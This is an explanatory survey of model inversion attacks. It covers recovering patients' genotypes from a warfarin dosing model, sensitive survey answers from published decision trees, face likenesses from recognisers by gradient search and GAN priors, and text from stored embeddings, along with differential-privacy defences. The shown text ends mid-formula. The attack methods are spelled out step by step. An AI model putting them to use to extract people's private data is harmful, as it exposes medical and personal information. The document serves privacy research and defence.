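# Model inversion attacks: from classifiers to embeddings, and what the attacker needs

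## What model inversion is and what an attacker may have

A model inversion attack uses a trained machine-learning model, or its outputs, to recover private data. Researchers first described one in 2014, against a model that suggests doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and a year later they extended it to face recognition. Much of the recent work concerns text. Many search and chat systems now store documents and messages as long lists of numbers, often on the assumption that nobody can turn the numbers back into words.

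How much an attacker can recover depends heavily on what they start with: a copy of the model, permission to query it, a stolen database, or public data that resembles the private data.

### Models, scores and embeddings

A trained model is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output y. The warfarin model takes a patient's demographic details, medical history and genetic markers, all written as numbers, and returns a dose. Training sets the function's internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs fit a collection of examples called the training data. The weights stay fixed after training.

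A classifier is a model that picks its output from a finite list of classes. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked face classifiers with 40 classes, one per person, and about 10,304 inputs, one per pixel, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015). Such a classifier computes a score for every class, then outputs the class with the highest score. The list of scores is called the confidence vector. With three people it might be (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), and the classifier would output the first person. A second photograph of the same person might score 0.97 for that person. The classifier outputs the same name for both photographs, so an attacker needs the scores to see which one fits better.

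Neural networks compute their outputs in stages called layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. One of the 2015 face recognisers had a single hidden layer of 3,000 units, each of which computed one intermediate number from the pixels. The network then computed 40 scores from those numbers. Intermediate numbers normally stay inside the model, but some systems split a network between two computers and send these numbers from one to the other.

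An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model, called an encoder, computes to represent a text, image or other input. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) write the encoder as φ and the embedding as e = φ(x). The open encoder GTR-base produces 768 numbers whether the input is a six-word question or a paragraph. One common method, described by Song and Raghunathan (2020) in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, is to compute a hidden vector for each word and average them. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, which lets a vector database search by meaning. For example, "I forgot my password" should be close to "cannot log in" and far from a soup recipe. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way.

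Last, the gradient gives the rate at which an output changes with each input. For f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ the gradient is (3, −2), so a small rise in x₁ raises the output by three times as much, and a small rise in x₂ lowers it by twice as much. The gradient of one person's score in the face recogniser has 10,304 entries, which an attacker can use to see which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the score. An attacker who saw only the scores could get nearly the same information by changing one pixel slightly at a time, but this would take more than ten thousand queries per step.

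### Two targets

Training-data inversion recovers attributes or likenesses of the people or records in a model's training data. With a face recogniser, the attacker knows a name that the model can return and adjusts an image until that name scores high. The result is a likeness of the person, not a particular photograph. The US standards agency NIST (2025) likewise states in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that model inversion produces representatives of a class and cannot directly reconstruct the training data.

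Some evidence suggests that these likenesses come from what a network has learned about telling people apart, not from stored copies. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) shuffled the identity labels on a set of face photographs, so that a network could fit them only by memorizing them. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on its training photographs, but inversion failed against it. They also trained networks on photographs with more than 97% of the pixels deleted, which did not significantly improve privacy.

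Input inversion recovers a particular input from the output or internal vector that the model computed for it, for example a message from its stored vector in a database. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, assume an attacker who has obtained a stored vector, knows which encoder produced it and can send their own texts to that encoder. They tested 800 short health-related prompts, each 60 to 80 characters long. From the vectors of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, their attack recovered 47.4% of the prompts exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The prompts came from a public collection of instructions, not patient records, so this figure doesn't estimate the recovery rate for clinical notes.

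Results about one target do not carry over to the other. A name covers every photograph of a person, so many different images would count as a good likeness, whereas a stored vector comes from one message and has one right answer. The remedies also differ. If a hospital removes a patient from the training set, that does not protect a message that the patient sends next year and that the encoder turns into a vector. The literature does not always separate the two targets. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) does, using "recovery" for a representative image of a person and "reconstruction" for a specific input. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines the attack in terms of training data but also covers attacks that start from an exposed embedding.

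### What the attacker may have

Attacks on models fall into levels of access.

| Access | What the attacker has | What one photograph yields on a face recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The architecture and weights | The scores, the hidden layers and a gradient for every pixel |
| Black-box | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | A name and, usually, the confidence vector |
| Label-only | Black-box access without scores | A name |

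Definitions of "black-box" and "white-box" vary. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, reserve "black-box" for attackers who see confidence scores. NIST's definition of "white-box" includes knowledge of the training data, so a white-box attacker would already have what training-data inversion tries to recover. Under that definition, an attacker with the weights but not the data is a "grey-box" attacker. Work on inversion generally uses the narrower sense in the table.

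Queries can be adaptive, meaning that the attacker chooses each one based on earlier answers, or fixed in advance, without that feedback. An adaptive attacker might darken the hair in a trial image, see the score for the target name rise from 0.40 to 0.55, keep the change and try the jawline next.

In principle, a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, by running the model on any input and ignoring the gradients. An attacker who sees confidence scores can likewise ignore them and use only the labels. The best possible attack therefore cannot get worse as access grows. Published attacks may not rank this way, because their results depend on how well they were designed as well as on the access they assume. The label-only attack of Kahla and colleagues did much better than an existing attack that used confidence scores, and about as well as the leading white-box attack.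 Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, call the white-box attacker the strongest, but observe that black-box attacks with image generators can give better results than equivalent white-box ones. Such comparisons date quickly, and the one by Kahla and colleagues, which used the white-box attacks of 2022, does not show how a label-only attack would fare against later ones.

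Having the weights also does not guarantee a usable gradient. Many deployed models are quantised: their developers have rounded weights and intermediate values to a small set of levels to save memory and time. A rounding function is flat between jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. When Liu and Zhu ran a standard white-box attack on two palmprint classifiers with 8-bit precision, the gradient was zero for one and the software could not compute it for the other. An attacker can still use query-based methods in such cases.

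Auxiliary data is whatever the attacker holds besides the target. For the warfarin model, it included population statistics and the other facts in the patient's record. For faces, it is typically a public collection of photographs, and Kahla and colleagues assume that none of the people in it appear in the private training set. The attacker learns what faces look like in general from these photographs, and uses the model to find what is particular to the target person. For text, Song and Raghunathan point out that unlabelled writing is easy to collect from the internet. An attacker who can also query the encoder can pair each public sentence with its embedding and, with enough pairs, train a model to recover text from embeddings. An attacker who cannot query the encoder may have to rely on leaked pairs or a surrogate model.

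### Neighbouring attacks and differential privacy

In membership inference, the attacker tries only to learn whether a given record was in the training set. Model stealing copies the model, often by training a substitute on the original's responses to queries. Verbatim extraction gets a language model to output passages of its training text word for word. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort these attacks by direction. Inversion, membership inference and extraction run from model to data, while stealing runs from model to model. Attackers can chain them by stealing a good copy of a model and then mounting white-box attacks on the copy.

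Differential privacy is the main formal guarantee against attacks on training data. It applies to a randomised procedure M, such as a training algorithm that adds noise as it goes. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. When ε and δ are both 0, the record makes no difference, and a larger ε permits a larger difference. The term δ is a small allowance for cases in which the bound fails.

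An old survey technique shows the idea. Each respondent flips a coin and, on tails, answers an embarrassing question truthfully. On heads, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with the trait answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone without it with probability 1/4, so a single "yes" doesn't prove that the respondent has the trait. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

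Real deployments can have far looser privacy guarantees. NIST reports that the 2020 US Census release used ε = 19.61, which allows one record to change the odds of a result by a factor of up to about 330 million. Worst-case bounds are often not tight, so the actual protection may be much better, but it is hard to say by how much.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. The 2015 face recognisers were trained on seven photographs of each person, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per photograph would be only ε = 7 per person, a factor of about 1,100 instead of 2.7. A guarantee about training also covers only the training data. A message that someone embeds afterwards would need another defence, such as noise in the embedding itself.

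### The general form of an inversion

Nearly all the attacks share one form. The attacker has observed an output y and looks for the input x that best explains it, weighted by how plausible x was to begin with. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x).

The factor p(y | x) measures how well a candidate x accounts for the output y. The factor p(x) is the prior, the attacker's belief about the data before using the model. Suppose a patient has one of two genetic variants, A with prior probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, and the observed dose would occur with probability 0.1 under A and 0.4 under B. The products are 0.07 for A and 0.12 for B, so the attacker guesses B, although it is the rarer variant, and is right in about 63% of such cases (0.12/0.19).

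With two candidates the attacker can try both. Nobody can try every possible image or sentence, so attacks on these usually replace the probabilities with a cost to minimise, which Zhou and colleagues write as

x̂ = arg min over x of L(f(x), y) + λR(x).

Here L measures the mismatch between the candidate's output and the observed one, R penalizes implausible inputs, and λ sets the balance between them. Taking negative logarithms of the two probabilities gives this expression with λ = 1. The attacker can run a new search for each target, or train a second model once on pairs of inputs and outputs and then use it to estimate each input in a single pass.

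A good prior matters more for some targets than for others. Countless images can score highly for a given name, and many of them look like static, so an attack on a deep face recogniser without a good prior tends to produce meaningless patterns. A text embedding narrows down its input more. Morris and colleagues define the problem as finding the text x whose embedding φ(x) has the largest cosine similarity to the stored vector e. They treat a similarity of exactly 1 as proof that the attacker has the original, because two texts almost never share an embedding. At lower similarities, the recovered text contains errors. For example, from the embedding of one clinical note, their method returned the invented name "Rhona Arntson" as "Rhona Arpson".

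A strong prior also makes a result harder to interpret, because a plausible reconstruction may come more from the attacker's general knowledge than from the leak. For example, many health questions start with "What are the symptoms of", which a language model could guess from very little information. Elaasar and Lopes ran no comparison with shuffled or missing vectors, so it is unclear how much of their 47.4% depended on the embedding and how much the attacker's model could have guessed without it.

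## Inferring one hidden attribute from a prediction

The first model inversion attack tried to infer one missing entry in a patient's record. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether someone who knew a patient's warfarin dose could use a dosing model to infer the patient's genes. Medical researchers often share patient data only with each other but publish the models they train on it. A published model might therefore expose people whose records nobody had released.

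Papers now differ on whether to call this attack model inversion, though the calculation is the same under either name. *Robust Privacy* (2026) classes it as attribute inference, because the attacker recovers only part of a record, and keeps "model inversion" for attacks that reconstruct representative samples of the training data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, treats attribute inference as partial inversion.

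### What the attacker knows about the patient

Warfarin is hard to dose. The right amount can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over weeks or months, until blood tests show that clotting time has settled in the target range. Dosing models are meant to predict this final dose, called the stable dose, in advance.

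Two genes help predict the dose. VKORC1 affects how the body recycles vitamin K, which blood needs for clotting, and CYP2C9 affects how the body breaks down drugs. Everyone has two copies of each gene, which gives three possible VKORC1 genotypes in the data (G/G, A/G and A/A) and six for CYP2C9. Together with age and height, the two genes account for 54% of the variation in the dose patients need.

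Fredrikson and colleagues used records that the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium had collected at 21 sites in nine countries. The records resemble many medical datasets that hospitals keep private, but they are public in de-identified form, so the researchers could check the attack's guesses. The consortium had already found that linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, predicted doses at least as well as more complicated methods. After removing patients with missing genotypes, the researchers trained a linear regression model on 2,644 patients and set aside 853 others for validation.

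The attacker knows the target's stable dose and can run the model on any input. They also have two kinds of statistics that studies commonly publish. The marginals give the frequency of each value of each attribute separately, such as the share of patients with genotype A/A or the share in their sixties. The error statistics describe how far the model's predictions tend to fall from the true dose. Finally, the attacker knows some of the target's other attributes, which the researchers set to either basic demographics (age group, race, height and weight) or everything in the record except the two genotypes.

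The attacker knows the dose the patient actually takes, but not the genotype, which the model needs to predict a dose. So they compute the model's prediction for each possible genotype and see which prediction fits the real dose best.

### Scoring each candidate genotype

Call the hidden attribute x_t, the known attributes x_K, the stable dose y and the model f. It is easiest to start with a model that never makes mistakes, so that f(x) = y for every patient. The attacker lists every complete record x′ that agrees with the known attributes and for which f(x′) = y. If p is the true joint distribution of attributes and doses, the probability that the hidden attribute has the value v is

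Pr[x_t = v | x_K, y] = Σ p(x′, y) over listed records with x′_t = v, divided by Σ p(x′, y) over all listed records.

The attacker doesn't know p, only its marginals, and many joint distributions share the same marginals. Fredrikson and colleagues choose among them by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that assumes the least beyond what the attacker knows. Here it makes all the attributes independent of one another:

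p(x, y) = p(y) · p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · p_d(x_d).

The factor p(y) and the denominator are the same for every candidate v, so the attacker can ignore both.

Real models do make mistakes. The attacker therefore drops the requirement that f(x′) = y and gives each record a weight π(y, f(x′)), the probability that the true dose is y when the model predicts f(x′). The score of a candidate becomes

score(v) = Σ π(y, f(x′)) · p₁(x′₁) · … · p_d(x′_d),

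where the sum runs over all records that match the known attributes and have x′_t = v. The attacker guesses the candidate with the highest score. For a linear regression, the usual assumption is that errors follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, which makes π proportional to exp(−(y − f(x′))² / 2σ²).

As an invented example, suppose there are two possible genotypes, the attacker knows everything else about the patient, the error has a standard deviation of 5, and the patient's stable dose is 31.

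| | First genotype | Second genotype |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Dose the model predicts | 30 | 40 |
| Distance from the known dose | 1 | 9 |
| Weight from the error model | exp(−1/50) = 0.980 | exp(−81/50) = 0.198 |
| Prior × weight | 0.392 | 0.119 |
| Posterior probability | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The attacker guesses the first genotype, even though it is less common. If the model were less accurate, its predictions would leak less information about the genotype. With an error of 20 instead of 5, both predictions would be plausible, the posterior for the first genotype would be only 0.42, and the attacker would guess the more common genotype.

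Gaps in the attacker's knowledge also weaken the guess. Suppose the attacker doesn't know whether the patient takes a second drug. One patient in five takes it, and it lowers the predicted dose by 8. Each genotype now has two candidate records, with predictions of 30 and 22 for the first genotype and 40 and 32 for the second. The second genotype now fits a dose of 31 better, because its prediction is 32 if the patient takes the drug. After adding up the weighted records, the posterior for the first genotype falls from 0.77 to 0.61.

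This method minimizes the average number of errors if its assumptions hold, but the independence assumption is the questionable one. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, call it very strong and recommend replacing the hidden value's overall frequency (its marginal) with its frequency among people who share the known attributes. For example, suppose 80% of one ancestry group and 20% of another, equally large group carry a variant. The overall frequency is 50%, but an attacker who knows the patient's ancestry should start from 80% or 20%. Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledge that marginals can be almost useless for some joint distributions, in which case the attacker needs more background information.

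The attack can also fail because the model contains too little information. If a model checks only whether an attribute lies above some threshold, its predictions reveal at most which side of the threshold a person is on. And the attacker has to run the model on every combination of unknown values, which is easy for three possible genotypes but infeasible for the pixels of a face.

### How well it worked on each gene

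The results differed sharply between the two genes. According to slides from a talk by Fredrikson and colleagues, the three VKORC1 genotypes had shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, so someone who always guessed the most common one would be right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, offer a scale for such gains, on which 0 is the best guess without the model and 1 is certainty:

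Adv = (P − p*) / (1 − p*),

where P is the attacker's success rate with the model and p* the rate without it. If p* is 36%, the VKORC1 attack scores about 0.34.

Fredrikson and colleagues also trained a classifier directly on patients' genotypes, to see how well a linear method could do with the original data. It was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. The attack did slightly better than the classifier on a measure that weights rare and common genotypes equally.

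About 75% of patients have the most common CYP2C9 genotype, and neither the attack nor the purpose-built classifier improved on the baseline of guessing it every time. A doctoral thesis by a co-author, Lantz (2016), *Machine Learning for Risk Prediction and Privacy in Electronic Health Records*, describes an earlier variant of the attack that ignored how common each genotype was. It got at most about half of the CYP2C9 genotypes right because it guessed rare ones too often. When Lantz put the genotype frequencies back, accuracy returned to roughly the baseline. The attack's accuracy on this gene therefore came almost entirely from the genotype frequencies rather than the dosing model.

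The attack was slightly more accurate on training patients than on validation patients, by 3 points for VKORC1 and 1.5 points for CYP2C9. The difference persisted on average over 100 rounds of cross-validation (p < 0.01). Most of the 22-point gain on VKORC1 therefore also applied to people whose records were not used in training, which is why Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, regard it as ordinary statistical inference.

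Releasing the data would have exposed the participants far more than the model did. Lantz tested an attacker who had the de-identified records and looked up the rows that matched a target's known attributes and dose. The lookup got at least 97% of the training patients' genotypes right for both genes. For validation patients, whose rows were not in the table, it found the VKORC1 genotype only 37% to 38% of the time, barely above the baseline. The model revealed more than the records did about the VKORC1 genotypes of people outside the training data.

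### Differential privacy and the simulated trial

Differential privacy was an obvious defence to try, but it limits only how much any one patient's record influences the model. The model can still learn the general relation between VKORC1 and dose, which the attack depends on. The added noise might help by making the model's estimate of that relation less accurate.

Fredrikson and colleagues tested two methods, each at ε values of 0.25, 1, 5, 20 and 100. The first, the functional mechanism, adds random noise to the function that linear regression minimises, so the fitted coefficients are somewhat wrong. The second sorts patients into bins, adds noise to the count in each bin and releases a synthetic dataset with the noisy counts. Anyone can then train a model on the synthetic data.

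With the first method, an ε of 1 or less protected patients well. The attack did no better on training patients than on others, and at ε = 1 it beat the VKORC1 baseline by only 5 points. But at ε = 5, training patients were again more exposed than others, and at ε = 20 the attack worked nearly as well as on a model without noise.

The synthetic datasets protected much less. At ε = 0.25, the strictest setting, an attacker could still identify the VKORC1 genotype of 55.2% of patients, according to Lantz. One likely reason is that a synthetic dataset preserves some relations between attributes, so the attacker no longer has to assume the attributes are independent.

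An inaccurate dosing model can injure people, so the researchers also simulated a clinical trial. They drew patients from the validation group and followed each for 90 simulated days under three ways of choosing the initial dose: a fixed 10 mg a day, the ordinary genetic model, and a differentially private one. After the first two days, the simulation adjusted doses in response to blood tests, as doctors would. A physiological model predicted each patient's clotting response, and the researchers estimated the risks of stroke and bleeding from published rates at different clotting levels.

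For ε up to 5, the private models generally did worse than the fixed dose, which uses no genetic information. The simulated risk of death or another serious outcome rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the fixed dose. The increase in deaths was statistically significant for both methods. At ε of 20 or more, there was some evidence that the private models reduced risk, but they offered little privacy at those settings. No tested setting both stopped the attack and kept patients as safe as current practice.

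That conclusion depended partly on the methods used in 2014. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) returned to the same data with output perturbation, a simpler technique that trains the model normally and then adds noise to its coefficients. Their models were accurate even at ε = 0.1, and in the simulated trial they carried much lower risks of death, stroke and bleeding than models made with the functional mechanism. But these models were also easier to invert, because output perturbation needed less noise for the same formal guarantee and so left the relation between gene and dose more intact. They proved that this effect is general and not specific to warfarin.

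A small ε does not by itself protect a patient's genotype. In the 2014 experiment, a small ε protected genotypes largely by making the model inaccurate. Output perturbation also satisfies differential privacy but without making the model so inaccurate, which helps the attacker as well as the doctor. The privacy guarantee still holds, because an attacker learns almost as much about a patient who stayed out of the study as about one who joined.

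Guo and colleagues calculated how much a differentially private model can help an attacker who already knows every training record except one attribute of one person. They found that the more values the attribute could take, the larger ε can be while still giving the same level of protection. A fairly large ε can protect a ten-digit number, which has ten billion possible values, but a genotype with three possible values needs a much smaller one.

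### Decision trees and the counts on their paths

In a 2015 paper, Fredrikson and colleagues applied the warfarin method to decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of tests on the inputs. Each record follows one path from the top to an end point, and the model outputs the most common class among the training records that ended there. BigML, a company that hosts models online, let its users publish trees for black-box or white-box access. White-box access included the number of training records that had followed each path.

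The black-box attack on decision trees is nearly the same as the one on the warfarin model. The trees output classes instead of doses, so the attacker replaces the bell curve with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class for records of each true class. The attack needed only two queries per person on one survey and four on the other.

The path counts give a white-box attacker something the warfarin attacker lacked, which is evidence of how attributes occur together. Take another invented example, in which 20% of people answered "Yes" to a sensitive question. A target's other answers leave two possible paths, one for "Yes" with 90 training records and one for "No" with 10. The marginals alone would suggest "No". If the attacker multiplies each marginal by the count on its path, "Yes" scores 0.2 × 90 = 18 and "No" scores 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the guess becomes "Yes".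 With 70 and 30 records, the scores would be 14 and 24, and the guess would stay at "No". An attacker who weighs the evidence this way guesses "Yes" only when the "Yes" path has more than four times as many records. (The formula printed in the paper also divides by a sum that would cancel the counts out, presumably a misprint.)

The researchers tested the attacks on trees that other people had trained on two surveys and published on BigML. The news site FiveThirtyEight had commissioned the first, which asked people how they liked their steak and whether they took various risks, such as cheating on a partner. After the researchers removed incomplete answers, 332 people remained. The second was part of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US residents. It asked 16,127 people how happy their marriages were and whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. The attacker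 tried to find out who had answered "Yes" to the cheating question in the first survey and the film question in the second.

The results use three measures, all given as percentages. Accuracy is the share of all guesses that were right, precision is the share of "Yes" guesses that were right, and recall is the share of actual "Yes" respondents whom the attacker identified.

| Method | Steak survey: accuracy | Precision | Recall | Marriage survey: accuracy | Precision | Recall |
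|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 86.4 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 80.3 | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Black-box attack | 85.8 | 85.7 | 21.1 | 80.0 | 38.8 | 1.0 |
| Always guess "No" | 82.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tree trained to predict the sensitive answer | 99.8 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 80.3 | 61.5 | 2.3 |

The white-box attack produced no false positives, but it identified few of its targets. The percentages correspond to about 12 of the some 57 people who had admitted to cheating in the steak survey, and only about 20 of roughly 3,000 people in the marriage survey. So few guesses also limit how much one can conclude from a precision of 100%. An attack that was wrong 22% of the time would still get 12 guesses in a row right about once in 20 tries.

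Accuracy obscures both the strength and the weakness of the attack. On the marriage survey, always guessing "No" was 82.0% accurate, while the white-box attack was 80.3% accurate. The attack's "Yes" guesses were all correct, so on the same people it should have been at least as accurate as always guessing "No". The two figures therefore cannot describe exactly the same people. The other three rows imply that about 19.8% of people answered "Yes", which would make always guessing "No" about 80.2% accurate. Even against that baseline, the attack improved accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

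Path counts helped most with precision. On the steak survey, the two attacks found the same share of people, but about one in seven of the black-box attacker's "Yes" guesses was wrong. On the marriage survey, most of that attacker's "Yes" guesses were wrong, although a precision of 38.8% is still about twice that of random guessing. The white-box attacker could be fairly confident about each person they named, which would matter more to a blackmailer than the average over 16,127 people.

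Being in the training data mattered much more here than it had for warfarin. The published trees were trained on everyone in the surveys, so the researchers trained 100 new trees on random halves of the data and compared the people inside and outside each half. Precision was up to 70 points higher and recall up to 20 points higher for people in the training half. Much of this is probably because a large tree can have paths that only a handful of people followed, and the counts on those paths describe those particular people, whereas a linear regression summarises thousands of patients in a few coefficients. The tree trained to predict the sensitive answer directly also found nearly everyone on the steak survey, probably because the researchers tested it on the same people it was trained on.

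### Moving the sensitive question within the tree

Fredrikson and colleagues also tested whether the sensitive question's position in the tree affects the attack. They modified a standard training algorithm so it could use the question about cheating only at a chosen level, from 1 at the top to 12. For each level, they trained trees on 100 random samples, each containing 90% of the steak survey, and measured the trees' accuracy and the white-box attack's success.

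The attack did worst when the question was near the top or the bottom of the tree. The top was the best position overall, because the trees were most accurate there and the attack was only 1% more accurate than always guessing "No". The researchers could partly explain the drop near the bottom. Once the algorithm had used most of the other questions, it often stopped splitting, so many branches never tested the sensitive answer. For people on those branches, the attacker could do no better than guessing "No". The trees used the question most often at level 8, about six times as often as at level 12.

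This defence has little downside, but the evidence for it is limited. The experiment used one small survey and trees that were already poor classifiers, with 30% to 40% accuracy. The researchers did not test an attacker who adapted to the defence. They also measured the attack's accuracy, which on this kind of data can stay close to the baseline even when the attacker identifies a few people with high confidence.

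Leaving the sensitive question out of the data may not protect the answer, because other attributes can reveal it. *SoK* describes work by Duddu and Boutet on models that return an explanation with each prediction. They inferred attributes such as race and sex from the explanations, even when the model had never received those attributes. Across four datasets and four types of model, the explanations alone revealed more than the predictions alone. Like the counts on a tree's paths, explanations are extra output that can help both users trying to understand a model and attackers.

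## Reconstructing a face by following the model's gradients

The warfarin attack tried every possible genotype, but there are too many possible images to try them all. Each face photograph in the 2015 experiments had 10,304 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, rather than one of many shades of grey, there would be 2^10,304 possible images, a number with about 3,100 digits.

Fredrikson and colleagues instead started from a blank image and used the gradient to improve it step by step, adjusting all the pixels at once. They had white-box access to the face recogniser but knew only the target's name. Their method, gradient descent, is also how most neural networks learn their weights.

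### Gradient descent on the pixels

Write f_t(x) for the classifier's confidence that image x shows the target person t. The attack minimises the cost

c(x) = 1 − f_t(x) + a(x),

where a(x) is an optional term for auxiliary data, such as a blurred photograph of the target. The main experiments left this term out, so the cost was simply the gap between the current confidence and 1. The algorithm then runs as follows:

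1. Start with an all-black image, x₀ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the cost, take a small step against it and clean up the result: xᵢ = Process(xᵢ₋₁ − λ∇c(xᵢ₋₁)), with λ = 0.1.
3. Repeat for at most 5,000 steps. Stop earlier if the cost has not improved for 100 steps or has reached a set threshold.
4. Return the image with the lowest cost.

The threshold in the paper seems to be a slip. The pseudocode stops when the cost is 0.99 or less, but a classifier that spreads its confidence evenly over 40 people gives each of them 0.025, for a cost of 0.975, so the attack could stop after a single step. The accompanying text reverses the inequality, which would never stop a successful run. The attack was presumably meant to stop at a confidence of 0.99, which is a cost of 0.01.

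To see what one step does, suppose a classifier takes a two-pixel image (x₁, x₂) and its confidence in the first of two people is σ(4x₁ − 2x₂), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For a mid-grey image, (0.5, 0.5), the confidence is 0.73 and its gradient is (0.79, −0.39). A step with λ = 0.1 brightens the first pixel to 0.58 and darkens the second to 0.46, which raises the confidence to 0.80.

Fredrikson and colleagues trained and attacked three small networks. They used a public set of 400 black-and-white photographs, ten of each of 40 people, and kept three of each person for validation.

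| Classifier | Hidden layers | Error on validation photographs | Average steps per attack | Average time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | None | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds |
| Multilayer perceptron | One, with 3,000 units | 4.2% | 3,096 | 21.6 minutes |
| Stacked denoising autoencoder | Two, with 1,000 and 300 units | 3.3% | 4,729 | 11.5 minutes |

Softmax regression has one weight per pixel for each person, much like the two-pixel classifier. Following its gradient therefore produces something close to a template of the target's face, which may be why this model was so quick to invert. The attacks on the autoencoder averaged nearly 5,000 steps, so many probably hit the step limit while still improving.

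For the first two models, the clean-up step left the image unchanged. An autoencoder learns to compress an image into a set of numbers and to rebuild the image from them. For this model, the attacker searched over the 1,000 numbers in the first hidden layer instead of over pixels. At every step the attack rebuilt the image, applied one filter to remove noise and another to sharpen edges, and compressed the result again. This removed much of the noise and made the face easier to recognise, but the attacker needs access to the network's layers.

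### The line-up test

To test whether the images were recognisable, the researchers hired people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw one reconstruction and five photographs, and either picked the person it showed or answered that the person was not there. The target was present in 80% of the trials. The model had not trained on the photographs of the target used in the test, so a worker could not succeed just by spotting a copied picture.

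For the softmax model, workers were right in 75% of all trials. When the target was in the line-up, they picked the right person up to 87% of the time. Random guessing among six answers would succeed about 17% of the time. Accuracy was lower for the other two models but still at least twice that of guessing. The perceptron's images showed only faint outlines of the features, and the autoencoder's were blurry.

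Skilled workers did better, at close to 95% for the softmax model. The researchers counted workers as skilled if they completed at least five tasks with at least 75% accuracy. Because this definition selects people who did well, the 95% is probably somewhat inflated. The line-ups were also small. Picking one face out of five is much easier than finding a stranger in a city, though it may be enough for someone who already has a few suspects.

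### Why pixel search fails on deep networks

The method stops working on the larger networks that modern face recognition uses. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) ran it against three deep classifiers trained on colour photographs of 1,000 celebrities. The search found images that the classifiers assigned to the intended people, but the images showed meaningless patterns rather than faces.

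Training teaches a classifier to tell photographs of different people apart, but not to give low scores to images that aren't faces. Real faces are a tiny fraction of all possible images, so a search that starts from a blank image and changes it to raise the score is unlikely to end at one. It will probably end at an image that scores highly but isn't a face. Researchers call misleading inputs of this kind adversarial examples, and usually study them as a way to fool a classifier on purpose.

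The target model's own confidence therefore can't show whether an attack worked. Most studies of face inversion instead use *attack accuracy*, which depends on a second classifier, called the evaluator:

attack accuracy = (reconstructions that the evaluator assigns to the targeted person) / (all reconstructions).

The evaluator has a different architecture or different weights from the target model, so a pattern that exploits quirks of the target is less likely to work on the evaluator too. With 1,000 people, random guessing would give an attack accuracy of 0.1%. Top-5 accuracy, a looser version, counts a success if the targeted person is among the evaluator's five highest-scoring identities.

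Researchers train or fine-tune the evaluator on the private photographs. A real attacker does not have these photographs, so they cannot compute attack accuracy. Researchers also disagree about how well the evaluator substitutes for a human judge.

An experiment with handwritten digits shows why the second classifier matters. In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2021), Chen, Kahla and colleagues attacked a classifier trained only on the digits 0 to 4, using public examples of 5 to 9. When they used an earlier attack to reconstruct a 0, it tended to produce a 6. The target classifier labeled the 6 as a 0 because it had no class for 6, but the evaluator, a second classifier trained on all ten digits, did not.

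By this measure, the pixel search scored 0% on all three of the deep face classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested.

### Searching among realistic faces

Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by restricting the search to images that look like faces. They first trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on public photographs of people who were not in the private training set. A GAN's generator G turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image, and its discriminator D scores how real an image looks. During training, the discriminator learns to tell photographs from generated images, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator scores highly. After training, most latent vectors produce a plausible face.

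They also added a term to the generator's training that rewards it for turning different latent vectors into images that the target model represents differently. Without this term, the target model could represent the images from many latent vectors the same way, and its scores would not help the attacker choose among them.

The attacker then freezes the generator and searches over z instead of pixels:

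ẑ = arg min over z of L_prior(z) + λᵢ · L_id(z),

L_id(z) = −log C(G(z)) and L_prior(z) = −D(G(z)).

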